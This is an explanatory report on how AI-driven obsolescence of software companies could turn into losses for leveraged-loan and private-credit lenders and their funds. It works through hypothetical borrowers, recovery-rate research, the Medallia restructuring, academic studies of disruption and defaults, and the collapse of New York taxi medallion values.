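# How rapid AI-driven obsolescence could spread through credit markets

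## What are leveraged loans, private credit and semi-liquid funds?

Leveraged loans and private credit are two of the main ways heavily indebted companies borrow in the United States. A leveraged loan is a loan to a company that already has a lot of debt; banks usually arrange it and then sell it to many investors. Private credit is lending by funds and other non-banks, which negotiate directly with the borrower and rarely trade the loan afterwards. Some of the money for private credit now comes through semi-liquid funds, which hold loans that are hard to sell but offer to buy back some of their units from investors, usually up to 5% a quarter. Each of the two loan markets totals roughly $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion, and software companies have borrowed heavily in both.

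Lenders to those companies assumed that customers would keep paying for the software. The Federal Reserve's May 2026 *Financial Stability Report* noted that investor sentiment had worsened since mid-2025, and attributed this to some prominent corporate defaults and concern that advances in AI would disrupt industries, particularly software. An obsolescence shock is a lasting fall in a company's or sector's earning power because a new technology does its job better or more cheaply. How far the damage would spread depends on who made the loans, on what terms and with whose money.

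### A software company changes hands

Marlow sells billing and scheduling software to dental practices. Its customers pay $300 million a year in subscriptions, and Marlow keeps $100 million after wages, servers and sales costs. This is its EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation), the usual measure for judging how much debt a company can carry. A private equity sponsor, an investment firm that buys companies to sell them later, agrees to pay $1.4 billion for Marlow, or 14 times EBITDA. This price is Marlow's enterprise value, which is what the whole business is worth to its lenders and owners together.

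The sponsor puts in $900 million from its own investors and arranges a loan for the other $500 million. Marlow, not the sponsor, owes the debt. Lenders compare the loan with Marlow's income and with the purchase price. Its leverage is 5 times EBITDA, and its loan-to-value ratio is 36%, so the business could lose almost two thirds of its value and a sale would still repay the loan.

Interest on such loans floats, at a market benchmark plus a fixed margin called the spread. If the total is 9%, Marlow pays $45 million a year and its EBITDA covers the interest 2.2 times. These figures are ordinary for private credit. *Private Credit and Leveraged Loan Markets* (Banegas, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) found that private credit borrowers had median leverage of 5.0 times and average interest cover of 2.2 times in 2025, compared with 3.2 and 3.7 times for leveraged loan borrowers. Reported leverage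 may be too low, because loan contracts often let a company add back costs it calls exceptional, which raises its reported EBITDA. Wealth Professional's *Private credit's retail boom is making regulators nervous* cited UBS research that put private credit leverage at 5 to 6 times EBITDA, and noted that the figure may be closer to 7 once such adjustments are removed.

The lenders get a first lien, the right to be repaid from Marlow's assets before anyone else. Private lenders commonly take a blanket lien, which covers everything the company owns. Zou (2026), in *Private Credit Markets Theory, Evidence, and Emerging Frontiers*, cites research that found blanket liens in 79% of direct lenders' loans and in fewer than 15% of banks'. Marlow has no factory to sell, so the lien covers its code, customer contracts and brand.

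The lenders may also get covenants, which are promises in the loan contract. A maintenance covenant might require Marlow to keep its debt below 7 times EBITDA at every quarterly test, so that a breach lets the lenders intervene while the company can still pay. *Private Credit Funds and the Retail Shift* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by the mid-2020s more than 90% of new US syndicated senior secured loans had no maintenance covenant, and fewer than 10% of direct loans above $500 million had one. Smaller private loans usually still have one.

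Marlow repays little of the $500 million before the loan matures, typically after five years. The plan is to repay the rest then with a new loan or from the sale of the company. If cash runs short before then, the lenders may accept payment in kind (PIK), adding the interest to the debt. A year of PIK interest would raise Marlow's debt from $500 million to $545 million. If Marlow stops paying altogether, it is in default. Suppose the lenders then take over the company and sell it for $300 million. Their recovery rate, the share of the money owed that they get back, is 60%. They lose $200 million, and the sponsor's investors have already lost all of their $900 million.

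### Two ways to raise $500 million

Marlow is big enough to have a choice of lender. It could hire a group of banks, called a syndicate, to arrange a leveraged loan. The banks commit to the terms, sell most of the loan to investors, and often keep a revolving credit line for the company's day-to-day needs. The main buyers are collateralised loan obligations (CLOs), which fund purchases of many leveraged loans by issuing notes of differing seniority. According to the data file for the Federal Reserve's *Private Credit and Leveraged Loan Markets* (2026), CLOs hold 67% of the market, and loan mutual funds and exchange-traded funds hold another 11%. Insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and banks own much of the rest directly. Insurers, pension funds and banks also buy CLO notes. Marlow's loan would trade, so it would have a market price every day.

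Marlow could instead borrow from a private credit manager, which would lend the whole sum alone or with a few others and expect to hold the loan until repayment. This costs more: Banegas and colleagues put the typical spread at 5 percentage points, compared with 4 on a leveraged loan, a difference of $5 million a year on $500 million. In return, the sponsor gets speed, privacy, certainty about the terms and a lender it can call to renegotiate when something goes wrong. The New York Fed's *NBFIs in Focus* (2025) reports that companies and their owners valued being able to renegotiate easily during the pandemic.

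Smaller companies rarely have the choice. Some 57% of the small firms in the Federal Reserve's data have borrowed only from private credit, compared with 16% of the large ones. Software companies are smaller than average, and 46% of them have borrowed only from private credit.

### Whose money private lenders use

Private credit funds take several forms, which differ most in how investors get their money out. The table shows each form's share of US private credit in the third quarter of 2025, based on Federal Reserve data. A business development company (BDC) is a regulated US fund that lends mainly to mid-sized private companies and publishes a list of its loans every quarter.

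| Vehicle | Share of US private credit | How investors get out |
|---|---|---|
| Private debt fund | 54.7% | They wait, typically 7 to 10 years, until the fund has collected its loans |
| Perpetual BDC | 18.7% | They ask for money back each quarter; most funds plan to cap the total at 5% of net asset value |
| Listed BDC | 12.4% | They sell their shares to someone else on a stock exchange |
| Middle-market CLO | 5.9% | They wait for repayment of their notes, or sell them |
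| Private BDC | 5.4% | Usually they wait until the company lists or winds up |
| Interval fund | 3.0% | The fund must offer to buy back at least 5% of its shares on set dates |

Pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds supply most of the money in private debt funds. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial regulators, estimates that private credit may make up around 10% of life insurers' portfolios and 3% of other insurers', according to Insurance Journal's *FSB Watchdog Flags Risks in Banks’ Growing Private Credit Ties* (2026). Much of the money in these funds therefore backs people's pensions and annuities.

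Individuals, mostly well-off, invest more directly through BDCs and interval funds. The semi-liquid vehicles are perpetual BDCs and interval funds. Together they had $241 billion of net assets, about a fifth of the total for all private credit vehicles, according to the Federal Reserve's May report. In early 2026 several of them received withdrawal requests far above the 5% cap, and most managers limited withdrawals to that amount.

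Investors enter and leave a semi-liquid fund at its net asset value (NAV), which is the fund's assets minus its debts. Nobody trades Marlow's loan, so the manager or an outside valuer has to estimate its value, usually once a quarter and with a model. These estimates move less than market prices do. In 2022, when interest rates rose sharply, an index of direct loans returned 6.3%, while syndicated loans lost 0.8% and high-yield bonds lost 11.2%. Wilson attributes part of the gap to floating interest and seniority, both real advantages, and part to the valuation method. It is hard to tell from returns alone how much each contributed.

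Most of these vehicles borrow from banks, which magnifies changes in their NAV. The average BDC has about $1 of debt for each dollar of equity. If it holds $100 of loans and owes $50, a 10% fall in the loans' value reduces NAV from $50 to $40, a 20% loss for investors. Private debt funds borrow much less, around 25 cents per dollar of equity.

### Why nobody agrees on the size of private credit

Institutional investors held $1.55 trillion of leveraged loans at the end of 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to a Federal Reserve report. The same report puts US private credit loans at about $1.4 trillion, a tenth of the debt of US nonfinancial companies.

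Published estimates of the size of private credit worldwide range from under $2 trillion to $3.5 trillion. In *Bank Lending to Private Credit*, Berrospide, Cai and colleagues (2025) estimate that it had reached $1.34 trillion in the United States and nearly $2 trillion worldwide by mid-2024. The FSB's *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (2026) gives a worldwide range of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion for the end of 2024. The Alternative Investment Management Association, the fund managers' trade body, puts the total at $3.5 trillion, as Seers reported for Reuters.

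Estimates of the size of private credit vary mostly because they count different things. The FSB counts direct loans to medium-sized companies. Wider definitions add infrastructure debt, property loans and loans secured on pools of assets, and the widest industry estimate that the FSB examined also includes farm lending, home mortgages and supply-chain finance. Industry totals of assets under management often include "dry powder" as well, which is money that investors have promised but managers have not yet lent.

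Estimates of the size of private credit depend on whether they count funds or loans. Stefanescu (2026), in *U.S. Private Credit Vehicles*, put the assets of US private credit vehicles at $1.9 trillion at the end of 2025, up from $240 billion in 2012. But private credit loans made up only 57% of the assets of private debt funds, and 26% for interval funds and their close relatives, tender offer funds, according to EconoTimes' *US private credit vehicles grow to $1.9 trillion in assets, Fed says* (2026). The Federal Reserve added private credit to its *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2026) only this year. The narrow count of company loans is the most useful for studying obsolescence, because broader counts can include assets such as toll roads, which AI is not about to replace.

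### Why lenders liked software

A traditional lender would have found Marlow an unusual borrower because its main assets are its employees and it has no land or machinery to seize. Yet by 2026 software had become the largest sector in private credit portfolios, and since 2020 it has accounted for about 21% of new private credit and 16% of new leveraged loans, according to Banegas and colleagues.

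Part of the explanation is that private equity firms needed loans to buy software companies in large numbers, but 2013 guidance from US regulators discouraged banks from lending more than about six times a company's EBITDA. Zou cites a study that attributed two thirds of non-bank lending to constraints on banks and found that companies with negative EBITDA were 32% more likely to borrow from a non-bank. Young software companies that spend everything on growth often have negative EBITDA.

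The borrowers also looked safe, and lenders' reasoning was sound given their assumptions. After 2015, more and more software companies sold subscriptions instead of licences, so lenders could estimate next year's revenue from this year's contracts. Serving one more dental practice costs Marlow very little, so it keeps a third of its revenue as EBITDA. It needs no new plant, so most of that EBITDA is available for interest. Most importantly, customers stayed, and dentists bill patients even in recessions. Suppose practices that account for 5% of revenue leave each year. With no new customers, Marlow's revenue after five years, when the loan matures, is still $232 million. If it also raises prices by 5% a year, revenue is $296 million, almost what it was at the start.

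Buyers paid high multiples for companies like this, which gave lenders the thick cushion reflected in Marlow's 36% loan-to-value ratio. But the cushion and the income both depend on it being a nuisance for a dental practice to change its billing system. A product that made switching easy would reduce both at the same time.

### A loss is not yet a crisis

Suppose that happens, and the lenders recover $300 million of their $500 million. If one of the lenders was a private debt fund, the pension funds and insurers that invested in it will get less money when it winds up. They can't withdraw before then, and the fund has few creditors of its own. *Private Credit, Balance Sheets and Financial Stability* reports that equity typically equals 65–80% of such funds' assets, compared with about 10% at US banks. A fund with 70% equity can therefore lose 70% of its assets before its own lenders lose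 anything, while a 10% loss would use up a typical bank's equity, and its depositors may leave well before that.

The Federal Reserve calls a financial system stable when households and businesses can still get the financing they need after a shock. By this standard, the size of a loss matters less than what it forces lenders to do next. A BDC may have to sell good loans to meet its bank's demands, or a semi-liquid fund may stop lending to keep cash for departing investors. If a sound company, such as a maker of dental chairs, then cannot renew its loan, Marlow's trouble has spread to a business that AI has not affected. The Federal Reserve distinguishes shocks, which are hard to predict, from vulnerabilities, which supervisors can monitor as they build up. Vulnerabilities include heavy borrowing by lenders and funding that can be withdrawn quickly. An obsolescence shock causes systemic stress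 only if enough of these vulnerabilities are present when it hits.

Experts disagree about how much risk private credit poses to the financial system. *Private Credit Balance Sheets and Financial Stability* judges that the funds, as now financed, are unlikely to pose risks like those of banks, but says trouble could develop through links with banks, losses on investors' own balance sheets and vehicles for individuals. The New York Fed points out that private lenders cannot borrow from the central bank in an emergency. In October 2026, Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook said that private credit did not seem to be adding to risks in the financial system for the moment, and that the authorities needed more information about it (Volkova, 2026, *Fed's Cook downplays systemic risks posed by private credit*). The Federal Reserve's May report called the risk from withdrawals limited and manageable,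 but added that if they continued, weaker borrowers could find credit expensive or hard to get.

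## How does obsolescence turn into a loss for a lender?

A software company can become unable to repay its loan while it is still profitable and paying its interest on time. This starts when customers leave or pay less, but much of the damage comes from a fall in the price buyers would pay for the whole business.

### From cancelled seats to an unpayable loan

A second hypothetical company, Halden, sells help-desk software and has more debt than Marlow. Its customers pay a fee for each employee who uses the product. These fees total $300 million a year, of which $100 million is EBITDA. A sponsor bought Halden for $1.5 billion, or 15 times EBITDA, using a $600 million loan at 10% interest. The loan-to-value ratio is 40%, and EBITDA covers the $60 million of annual interest 1.7 times.

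Then AI agents start answering the enquiries that help-desk staff used to handle. An airline with 1,000 users renews for 700. A retailer keeps all its users but uses a quote from a new competitor to bargain for a discount. Halden's revenue falls by $20 million, or 7%. Its wages and server bills stay the same, so EBITDA also falls by $20 million, or 20%.

The credit rating agency KBRA (2026) examined 495 software and technology borrowers. Direct lenders told the agency about early signs of this kind, with sales taking longer to close and customers moving money to AI projects. The lenders also said that most performance measures remained broadly stable.

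With EBITDA of $80 million, Halden still covers its interest 1.3 times. A buyer, however, pays for the profits of later years. Suppose buyers want a return of 10% a year, and three quarters of EBITDA is left as cash after tax and investment. If that cash grows at a steady rate forever, the multiple of EBITDA they will pay is:

multiple = 0.75 ÷ (0.10 − growth rate)

If buyers expect profits to grow by 5% a year, the multiple is 15. It falls to 7 if they expect profits to shrink by 0.7% a year, and to 4 if they expect a decline of almost 9% a year. So the multiple can halve just because buyers decide that Halden has stopped growing.

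Halden is worth $560 million at 7 times its earnings of $80 million, which is $940 million less than the sponsor paid. The $20 million fall in earnings accounts for $300 million of the difference at the old multiple of 15, and the lower multiple accounts for the other $640 million.

When the loan matures, Halden doesn't have $600 million to repay it, so it looks for a new lender. One that wants the same 40% loan-to-value ratio offers $224 million, leaving Halden $376 million short. A lender willing to take more risk might consider the full $600 million, but at 13% interest Halden would owe $78 million a year out of its $80 million of EBITDA. EconoTimes' *Software Loan Yields Rise Above 13% as $65 Billion Maturity Wall Nears* gave that as the going rate in late November 2026.

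Halden could have this problem without losing any customers. If its EBITDA stayed at $100 million but the multiple fell to 7, the company would be worth $700 million. A cautious lender would then offer $280 million, less than half of what Halden owes.

### Why the sponsor may walk away

The sponsor is the obvious candidate to cover the shortfall. Its decision depends on whether the company is worth more than its debt. The table compares Halden's obsolescence shock with a recession that reduces EBITDA by the same amount. In the recession, buyers expect profits to recover, so the multiple falls only to 11.

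| $ million | At purchase | Recession | Obsolescence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBITDA | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Multiple | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Enterprise value | 1,500 | 880 | 560 |
| Existing debt as a share of value | 40% | 68% | 107% |
| Interest cover | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| New loan at 40% of value | 600 | 352 | 224 |
| Cash the sponsor must add | 0 | 248 | 376 |
| Sponsor's stake afterwards | 900 | 528 | 336 |

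In the recession, the sponsor pays $248 million to keep a stake worth $528 million. In the obsolescence case, it would pay $376 million for a stake worth $336 million, so it does better by giving the company to the lenders. The size of the new loan doesn't affect this choice. If the company is worth V, owes D and can borrow L from a new lender, the sponsor pays D − L and gets a stake worth V − L, so it gains only when V is greater than D.

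A lender that waits after a recession will also probably get all its money back, because EBITDA may return to $100 million within a couple of years. An obsolescence shock is by definition lasting, so waiting may make the loss bigger. S&P Global Ratings drew the same contrast in March 2026 but found it reassuring, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Won’t Trigger Wave of Downgrades in Software Sector, S&P Says* (2026). S&P expected AI's effect on credit to be gradual and to vary by company, unlike the sudden shock of the pandemic, though it noted that refinancing risk remained. A gradual decline gives companies time to cut costs or rebuild their products, but it helps less with refinancing, because buyers can change their view of Halden's next ten years in an afternoon.

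Real sponsors have other reasons to pay. They need lenders for their next deal, and a modest sum may give the company another year in which it could improve. According to an article on Mondaq, a site that carries commentary by professional firms, sponsors will fight for their companies to protect their reputations, and private equity firms have about $1.7 trillion of uninvested money to do it with. But that money belongs to investors who expect a return, and much of it is in newer funds that don't own the struggling companies. KBRA expects sponsor support to depend on how defensible each business is, and says that lower multiples and uncertainty about AI may make sponsors less willing to add capital.

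If the sponsor refuses, Halden defaults or negotiates. The lenders might sell the company, or cancel some of the debt in exchange for ownership. Before legal costs, a sale at 7 times EBITDA gives them $560 million, or 93% of what they lent. A sale at 4 times EBITDA gives them $320 million, or 53%. Once the sponsor's stake is worth nothing, each one-point drop in the multiple costs the lenders 13 cents per dollar lent.

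### Defaults and low recoveries come together

Lenders estimate their losses in advance with a simple formula:

expected loss = probability of default × exposure × (1 − recovery rate)

Exposure is the amount owed at the time of default. Suppose a fund has $1 billion of software loans, 3% of them default in a normal year, and it recovers 75% of what those borrowers owe. Its expected loss is $7.5 million. If the default rate triples and the recovery rate stays the same, the loss also triples, to $22.5 million. If the recovery rate also falls to 40%, the loss is $54 million, about seven times the normal amount.

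Mora (2012), in *What Determines Creditor Recovery Rates?*, found that US recoveries from 1978 to 2010 tended to be lower in years with more defaults, with a correlation of −0.4. Many risk models have ignored this link, treating the recovery rate as constant or as varying independently of defaults. Mora also cites simulations by Altman, Brady, Resti and Sironi, in which a bank that ignored the link would understate its potential large losses by roughly 30%.

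Halden can't refinance because its enterprise value has fallen below its debt. That same value determines how much its lenders recover, so the chance of default and the size of the loss rise together. If Halden's problem were a bad manager, the damage would be limited to Halden, and a healthy competitor might pay a good price for its customers. But if AI lowers the valuation multiple for every help-desk company, more of them will owe more than they are worth, and lenders will recover less from each one that fails.

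Buyers may also be hard to find. Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity*, explained why distressed companies may have to sell assets for less than their value in best use. The buyers who could make the best use of an asset tend to be in the same industry, so they are likely to be in financial trouble at the same time. Mora gives used aircraft as the classic example, since the natural buyers are other airlines. Halden's code and contracts would be worth most to another help-desk company, but its competitors are losing customers to the same AI products and also have loans to refinance.

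In *Does industry-wide distress affect defaulted firms?* (2007), Acharya, Bharath and Srinivasan tested this idea on US companies that defaulted between 1982 and 1999. Creditors recovered significantly less when the company's whole industry was in distress. The effect was larger when the surviving companies were short of cash and when other industries had little use for the assets. Failed companies in distressed industries also spent longer in bankruptcy and were more likely to emerge restructured than to find a buyer. The fall in recoveries was greatest for senior unsecured creditors, so it may be smaller for lenders to companies like Halden, most of whom have security.

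Obsolescence is in one way worse for lenders than the fire sales Shleifer and Vishny described. In a fire sale, the asset is still useful and only the buyers are short of money, so a lender that can wait for them to recover may get a better price. Halden's software would be worth less even to a buyer with plenty of cash. However, some potential buyers are not in trouble. A large technology company might pay for Halden's customer relationships to sell those customers its own AI product.

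### What lenders recover when there is little to seize

Most corporate lenders depend on the value of the business as a whole, not just the software lenders who are often criticised for lending to companies with no physical collateral. *Two Tales of Debt* (Kermani and Ma, 2020) uses valuations from US bankruptcy filings between 2000 and 2016 to estimate what listed companies' assets would be worth if sold piece by piece. Plant, equipment, inventory and unpaid invoices would raise only 23% of the average company's total book assets. Companies restructured as going concerns, which kept operating, were worth 81% of book assets on average. Kermani and Ma also found that recoveries on loans against a company's cash flow depended on this going-concern value and had little to do with what its separate assets would fetch.

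This kind of lending works well as long as a failed company has a sound business apart from its debts. Fitch Ratings' *US Revolvers Show Elevated Utilization, Solid Bankruptcy Recoveries* (2024) covered 411 revolving credit lines to bankrupt companies. Lenders recovered 96% on lines backed by specific assets and 80% on lines backed by cash flow. An obsolescence shock reduces a company's value as an operating business, and a lender to a software company then has very little else to sell.

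Estimates of what lenders would recover from software companies vary widely. The Mondaq article puts the historical average for senior secured loans at 60 to 80 cents on the dollar. A Bloomberg column carried by Advisor Perspectives cites Fitch data showing that most direct lenders have recovered more than three quarters of their money after a default, though in several cases they got back very little. The same column reports that John Zito of Apollo Global Management, one of the largest private lenders, said a loan to a generic small or mid-sized software company might recover 20 to 40 cents.

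Recent results for loans in general fall between these figures. According to Bloomberg Law's *Private Equity Leans on Weaker Credit Safeguards, Moody’s Says* (2025), lenders recovered 57% on first-lien loans without maintenance covenants between 2023 and mid-2025, and 66% on loans with them. InvestmentNews' *Private equity leans on weaker credit safeguards, Moody’s says* puts the long-term averages at 64% and 75%. Only seven loans in the recent sample had strong covenants, so the difference is weak evidence that covenants help. Tony Yoseloff, chief investment officer of the hedge fund Davidson Kempner, put average first-lien recoveries over the past five years below 40 cents on the dollar and expected software to do worse, Quartz reported.

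Part of the disagreement probably arises because some studies use the market price of a loan a month after default, while others use the final payout. Mora notes that negotiated exchanges usually return more than bankruptcies, so the mix of cases matters too. Historical averages also include few software companies, and hardly any whose product had become obsolete.

For Zito to be right in Halden's case, lenders would have to recover only 20 to 40 cents on the dollar of their $600 million, which means selling the company for $120 million to $240 million. At a multiple of 4, its EBITDA would have to be between $30 million and $60 million, or 40% to 70% below where it started. A fall that large is plausible for a product that an AI system can copy outright, but it would be surprising for software that holds a hospital's patient records.

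### How lenders put off the loss

Months or years can pass between the fall in a company's value and a recorded default. Some of the delay comes from the terms of the original loan. For fast-growing software companies with little or no profit, many lenders based the size of the loan on annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of subscriptions, instead of EBITDA. A company with $300 million of ARR might borrow $600 million on the understanding that profits would follow. The covenants on these loans typically start with a revenue test and switch to an EBITDA test later (Vukelj 2026, *Private Credit*). Until the switch, a borrower can pass its tests without earning enough to pay its interest. Revenue also falls late, because a customer who has decided to leave keeps paying until the contract ends.

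Payment in kind (PIK) is another source of delay. If Halden's lenders let it add all its interest to the debt for three years, it would owe $799 million instead of $600 million. It would not have missed a payment, and the lenders would have recorded $199 million of income without receiving any cash. If the company were still worth $560 million, their recovery rate would have fallen from 93% to 70%. PIK can also be a sensible investment, since Halden would have at least $180 million more to spend and might build a product that customers want, but the lenders would be risking money they could have collected.

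Lenders can also extend the maturity, usually in exchange for a higher interest rate. This avoids a default that might happen only because the loan came due in a bad month. Extension is costly if the decline continues. Suppose Halden pays its interest for two more years but loses 10% of its value each year. The lenders would then recover 76% instead of the 93% they could have recovered without the extension, though the extra interest would make up some of the difference.

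The customer-feedback company Medallia went through most of these stages. The private equity firm Thoma Bravo bought it in 2021 for $6.4 billion, with a loan of more than $2 billion sized on recurring revenue. According to Octus' *PIK, Nonaccrual, Swap*, the original loan-to-value ratio was below 30%, and Medallia could pay part of its interest in kind. That interest, along with new loans for acquisitions, raised the debt to about $2.8 billion. Medallia missed the performance targets that would have turned the debt into an ordinary cash-paying loan. At the end of 2025 the lenders let the in-kind arrangement expire, which raised the annual cost of the debt to about $300 million, compared with Medallia's annual earnings of $200 million.

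In February 2026 one Blackstone fund valued its Medallia loan at 78 cents on the dollar and said this implied that the company had lost over 70% of its original value. Owners and lenders had together put in about $7.9 billion. At 78 cents on the dollar, the $2.8 billion debt was worth $2.2 billion, or 28% of that sum, which is consistent with the fund's estimate. By the end of March another Blackstone fund valued its loan at 60 cents. Lenders recognised the loss at different speeds. In the third quarter of 2025, Apollo valued its Medallia loan at 77% of face value and FS KKR valued its loan at 91%, according to 9fin.

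Thoma Bravo then declined to put in more money, and in June the lenders agreed to take over Medallia, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blackstone-Led Creditors Take Over Ailing Software Firm Medallia* (2026). They are adding $150 million in new capital, partly to speed up the company's work on AI. Latham & Watkins (2026), the lenders' law firm, expected the deal to close before the end of the year.

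Medallia is good evidence for the mechanism, since an equity cushion of more than 70% did not protect its lenders. It is weaker evidence that AI causes such losses, because the sponsor blamed poor execution, Blackstone blamed a slow turnaround, and the 2021 purchase price reflected much lower interest rates.

### Can lenders simply wait for repayment?

The best argument against a large loss, which the Mondaq article makes, is that lenders only need a software company to survive until its loan is repaid. Because borrowers often refinance early, lenders typically hold private loans for only three or four years. A software company losing customers to AI will usually decline over years, and its contracts will keep producing cash in the meantime, so its lenders may be repaid even if its shareholders lose everything. A manager worried about AI can stop making software loans and wait for the existing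 ones to be repaid, which will remove most of the exposure within four years.

Lenders have a shorter horizon than shareholders, and a slow decline is much less dangerous for them. But loans last only three or four years on average because another lender refinances them or a buyer, often using borrowed money, takes over the company. A single fund can run off its software loans this way if other funds are willing to replace them, but not if every fund tries at once, because no fund would then be making the new loans.

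Halden could not repay the loan from its earnings. Of its $80 million of EBITDA, $20 million goes on tax and investment and $60 million on interest, which leaves nothing to repay the principal. Its interest cover of 1.3 looks comfortable because the ratio leaves out tax and investment. Scheduled repayments on such loans are also small, typically about 1% a year, according to Octus' *Underwriting Software Loans Used to Be Easy. Now Comes The Hard Part*. After four years of them, Halden would still owe $576 million.

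Vukelj reports that software companies found it difficult to attract new lenders in 2026, and that most private credit deals for them that year were refinancings and extensions by their existing lenders. Several private credit firms turned down a $2.5 billion refinancing, despite its much higher yield, for Sophos, a cybersecurity company with a loan due in March 2027. Sophos's existing lenders agreed to an extension in the autumn. KBRA found that some lenders would not even extend their existing loans to companies that were underperforming or looked vulnerable to AI.

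Some companies could still refinance if they paid enough. Calero, which makes expense-management software, borrowed $350 million from a new lender at 6.5 percentage points over the benchmark and repaid two earlier lenders. Its product is not considered immune to AI, so some lenders will take that risk if the rate is high enough. Cotality, a property-data company, raised about $5.3 billion after weak demand forced it to change the terms. The hardest period may be ahead, because software debt coming due rises steeply in 2028 (Li, Weng and Lu, 2026, *Quantifying Software Risk in CLOs*).

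Lenders can also take control of the company and recover what they can from its remaining cash flow. The Mondaq article describes how a restructuring specialist would cut costs hard and use all the incoming cash to pay down the debt. Suppose Halden's lenders take over, stop developing the product and collect $80 million in the first year, then 15% less each year. They would eventually receive $533 million. At a 10% discount rate, that is worth $320 million today, or 53% of the loan, the same as selling the company for 4 times EBITDA. This is still a large loss on a loan that looked safe at 40% of the company's value.

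The run-off argument works much better for companies with less debt. If Halden had borrowed $300 million instead of $600 million, its interest would be $30 million a year, leaving $30 million to repay the loan in the first year and more each year after that. If EBITDA held at $80 million, the debt would be down to about $161 million after four years. Even if the company were then valued at only 4 times EBITDA, the debt would be about half its value, and a new lender might well refinance it.

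## What happened to lenders in earlier technological upheavals?

Halden is hypothetical, but new technology has displaced many real companies that owed money. Their histories show how fast a business can lose its value, how much its lenders get back and whether anyone else suffers. They also show that obsolescence is rarely a borrower's only problem. New York's taxi owners and American coal companies, directory publishers and telecoms companies all faced new technology and had also borrowed too much.

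### Defaults rise after newcomers succeed

The broadest evidence comes from the US corporate bond market. In *Disruption and Credit Markets*, Becker and Ivashina (2022) tested whether established companies default more often after new ones do well in their industry. They had no direct measure of disruption, so they used three proxies, each covering the previous five years: venture capital investment in the industry, the returns venture funds earned there, and the share of its listed companies that had recently gone public. Venture investment shows where people hope to overturn an industry, while the other two measures show where newcomers have succeeded.

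The sample runs from 1970 to 2019 and covers 30 industries. Becker and Ivashina left out bonds issued by recently listed companies, so the defaults they counted were those of incumbents. They then fitted a proportional hazard model, which has roughly this form:

default risk next year = baseline × exp(β × disruption + industry effect + year effect)

The industry effect accounts for lasting differences between industries, such as airlines always defaulting more than brewers. The year effect accounts for recessions and credit crunches, which hit every industry together. The coefficient β therefore measures whether an industry with more newcomers than usual later has more defaults than usual, compared with other industries in the same year.

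Becker and Ivashina report that a one-standard-deviation increase in disruption is associated with a default risk 63% higher when disruption is measured by venture investment, 480% higher when measured by venture returns, and 126% higher when measured by new listings. The base default rate is 0.7% a year.

These figures are probably too high. In this kind of model, raising a variable by one standard deviation, σ, multiplies the risk by exp(β × σ), where β is the variable's coefficient. For new listings, the paper's main results give β as 2.269 and its summary statistics give σ as 0.124, so the risk rises by 32% (exp(0.281) = 1.32). The same calculation gives increases of 16% for venture investment and 39% for venture returns. A simpler linear model in the paper estimates increases of 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points on a default rate of about 1%, and these are also much closer to the smaller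 figures. The larger figures may be left over from an earlier draft, which analysed individual bonds instead of companies.

Even the smaller effects matter to a lender. An average company's risk of defaulting within five years rises from 4.9% to 7.1% under the linear estimate for venture returns.

Becker and Ivashina think that changes such as the internet or deregulation, rather than venture capital itself, help newcomers and hurt incumbents at the same time. Newcomers tended to thrive when incumbents were more likely to default, which supports this explanation. If most defaults came from shocks that hurt old and new companies alike, such as a recession or a jump in fuel prices, newcomers would have tended to thrive when incumbents were safe. Companies that defaulted also lost about a quarter of their market share in a year, while the markets they sold into grew. If newcomers were just moving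 into industries already in decline, earlier defaults would have predicted more venture investment, but they did not.

Defaults were higher in industries where individuals had filed many patents, and lower where companies had. This suggests that new technology protects lenders when the borrower owns it, and so is not inherently bad for them.

It is less clear how much of the total default rate is due to disruption. In *Disruption and the Credit Markets*, a summary of an earlier version of Becker and Ivashina (2023), Becker (2019) reported that annual defaults on US corporate bonds rose from 0.12% to 0.46% between the first and second halves of 1970–2016. He attributed around 80% of the increase to disruption. The 2023 version, published in the *Journal of Finance*, claimed more cautiously that disruption was central to understanding defaults.

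The largest companies and those with very little debt mostly escaped the higher default risk. The gap in default risk between disrupted and quiet industries was widest among young, mid-sized and heavily indebted companies. Sponsor-owned software companies such as Halden are usually mid-sized and always heavily indebted, so their lenders may face more risk than the average effect for bond issuers implies.

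The defaults also peaked about five years after the middle of the five-year listing window. The correlation was strongest two or three years after the window ended, so listings between 1991 and 1995 were associated with defaults in 1998. Private loans usually end in less than five years, so many of the lenders present when newcomers arrive will be repaid before defaults peak, and those who refinanced the loans will take the losses. On the same timetable, defaults caused by AI companies that have grown since 2023 would peak around 2030, though AI products have spread faster than most earlier technologies.

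Bond investors noticed the danger but may not have demanded enough extra yield to cover it. An increase of one standard deviation in new listings added 7 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) to the yield on new bonds. If defaults rise by a third from 1% a year and investors recover 40%, the extra loss is about 20 basis points a year. The comparison is rough because the yields are for individual bonds and the defaults are for companies. The premium was larger for high-yield bonds, at 33 basis points, but their normal default rate is also higher.

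### New York taxi medallions

A medallion is a permit to pick up passengers who hail a taxi in the street. New York capped the number in 1937, and owners could sell their medallions or borrow against them. A medallion is useful only for earning fares, so, like Halden's software, it is worth whatever buyers think its future income is worth.

Individual New York taxi medallions sold for an average of $863,742 at an auction in February 2014, according to the Taxi Medallion Task Force (2020), which the city set up to study the collapse. By January 2018 the average sale price was $188,796, a fall of 78% in four years. By November 2019 it was $164,518, and two thirds of that year's transfers were foreclosures. Medallion taxis made about 485,000 trips a day in 2014 and 296,000 in early 2018, when Uber, Lyft and the other app companies were making 600,000.

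Fare income fell less than medallion prices. Average fares per taxi dropped by 52% between September 2013 and September 2019, to $225 a day, according to figures the Taxi Medallion Task Force (2020) published with its report. Operating costs explain part of the difference. A taxi costs nearly as much to run without passengers, so profits fell by a larger percentage than fares. The rest reflects a fall in medallion prices relative to profits. Buyers may have expected fares to keep declining, or they may have been paying far too much in 2014.

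There is also good evidence for the second explanation. The task force blamed speculation and risky lending as well as the apps. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Brian M. Rosenthal of The New York Times* (2020) describes a Pulitzer-winning investigation that showed how lenders had profited from predatory loans to drivers. In 2014, one driver who earned about $30,000 a year signed a loan that required him to pay $1.7 million. A loan like that could have failed even without competition from Uber.

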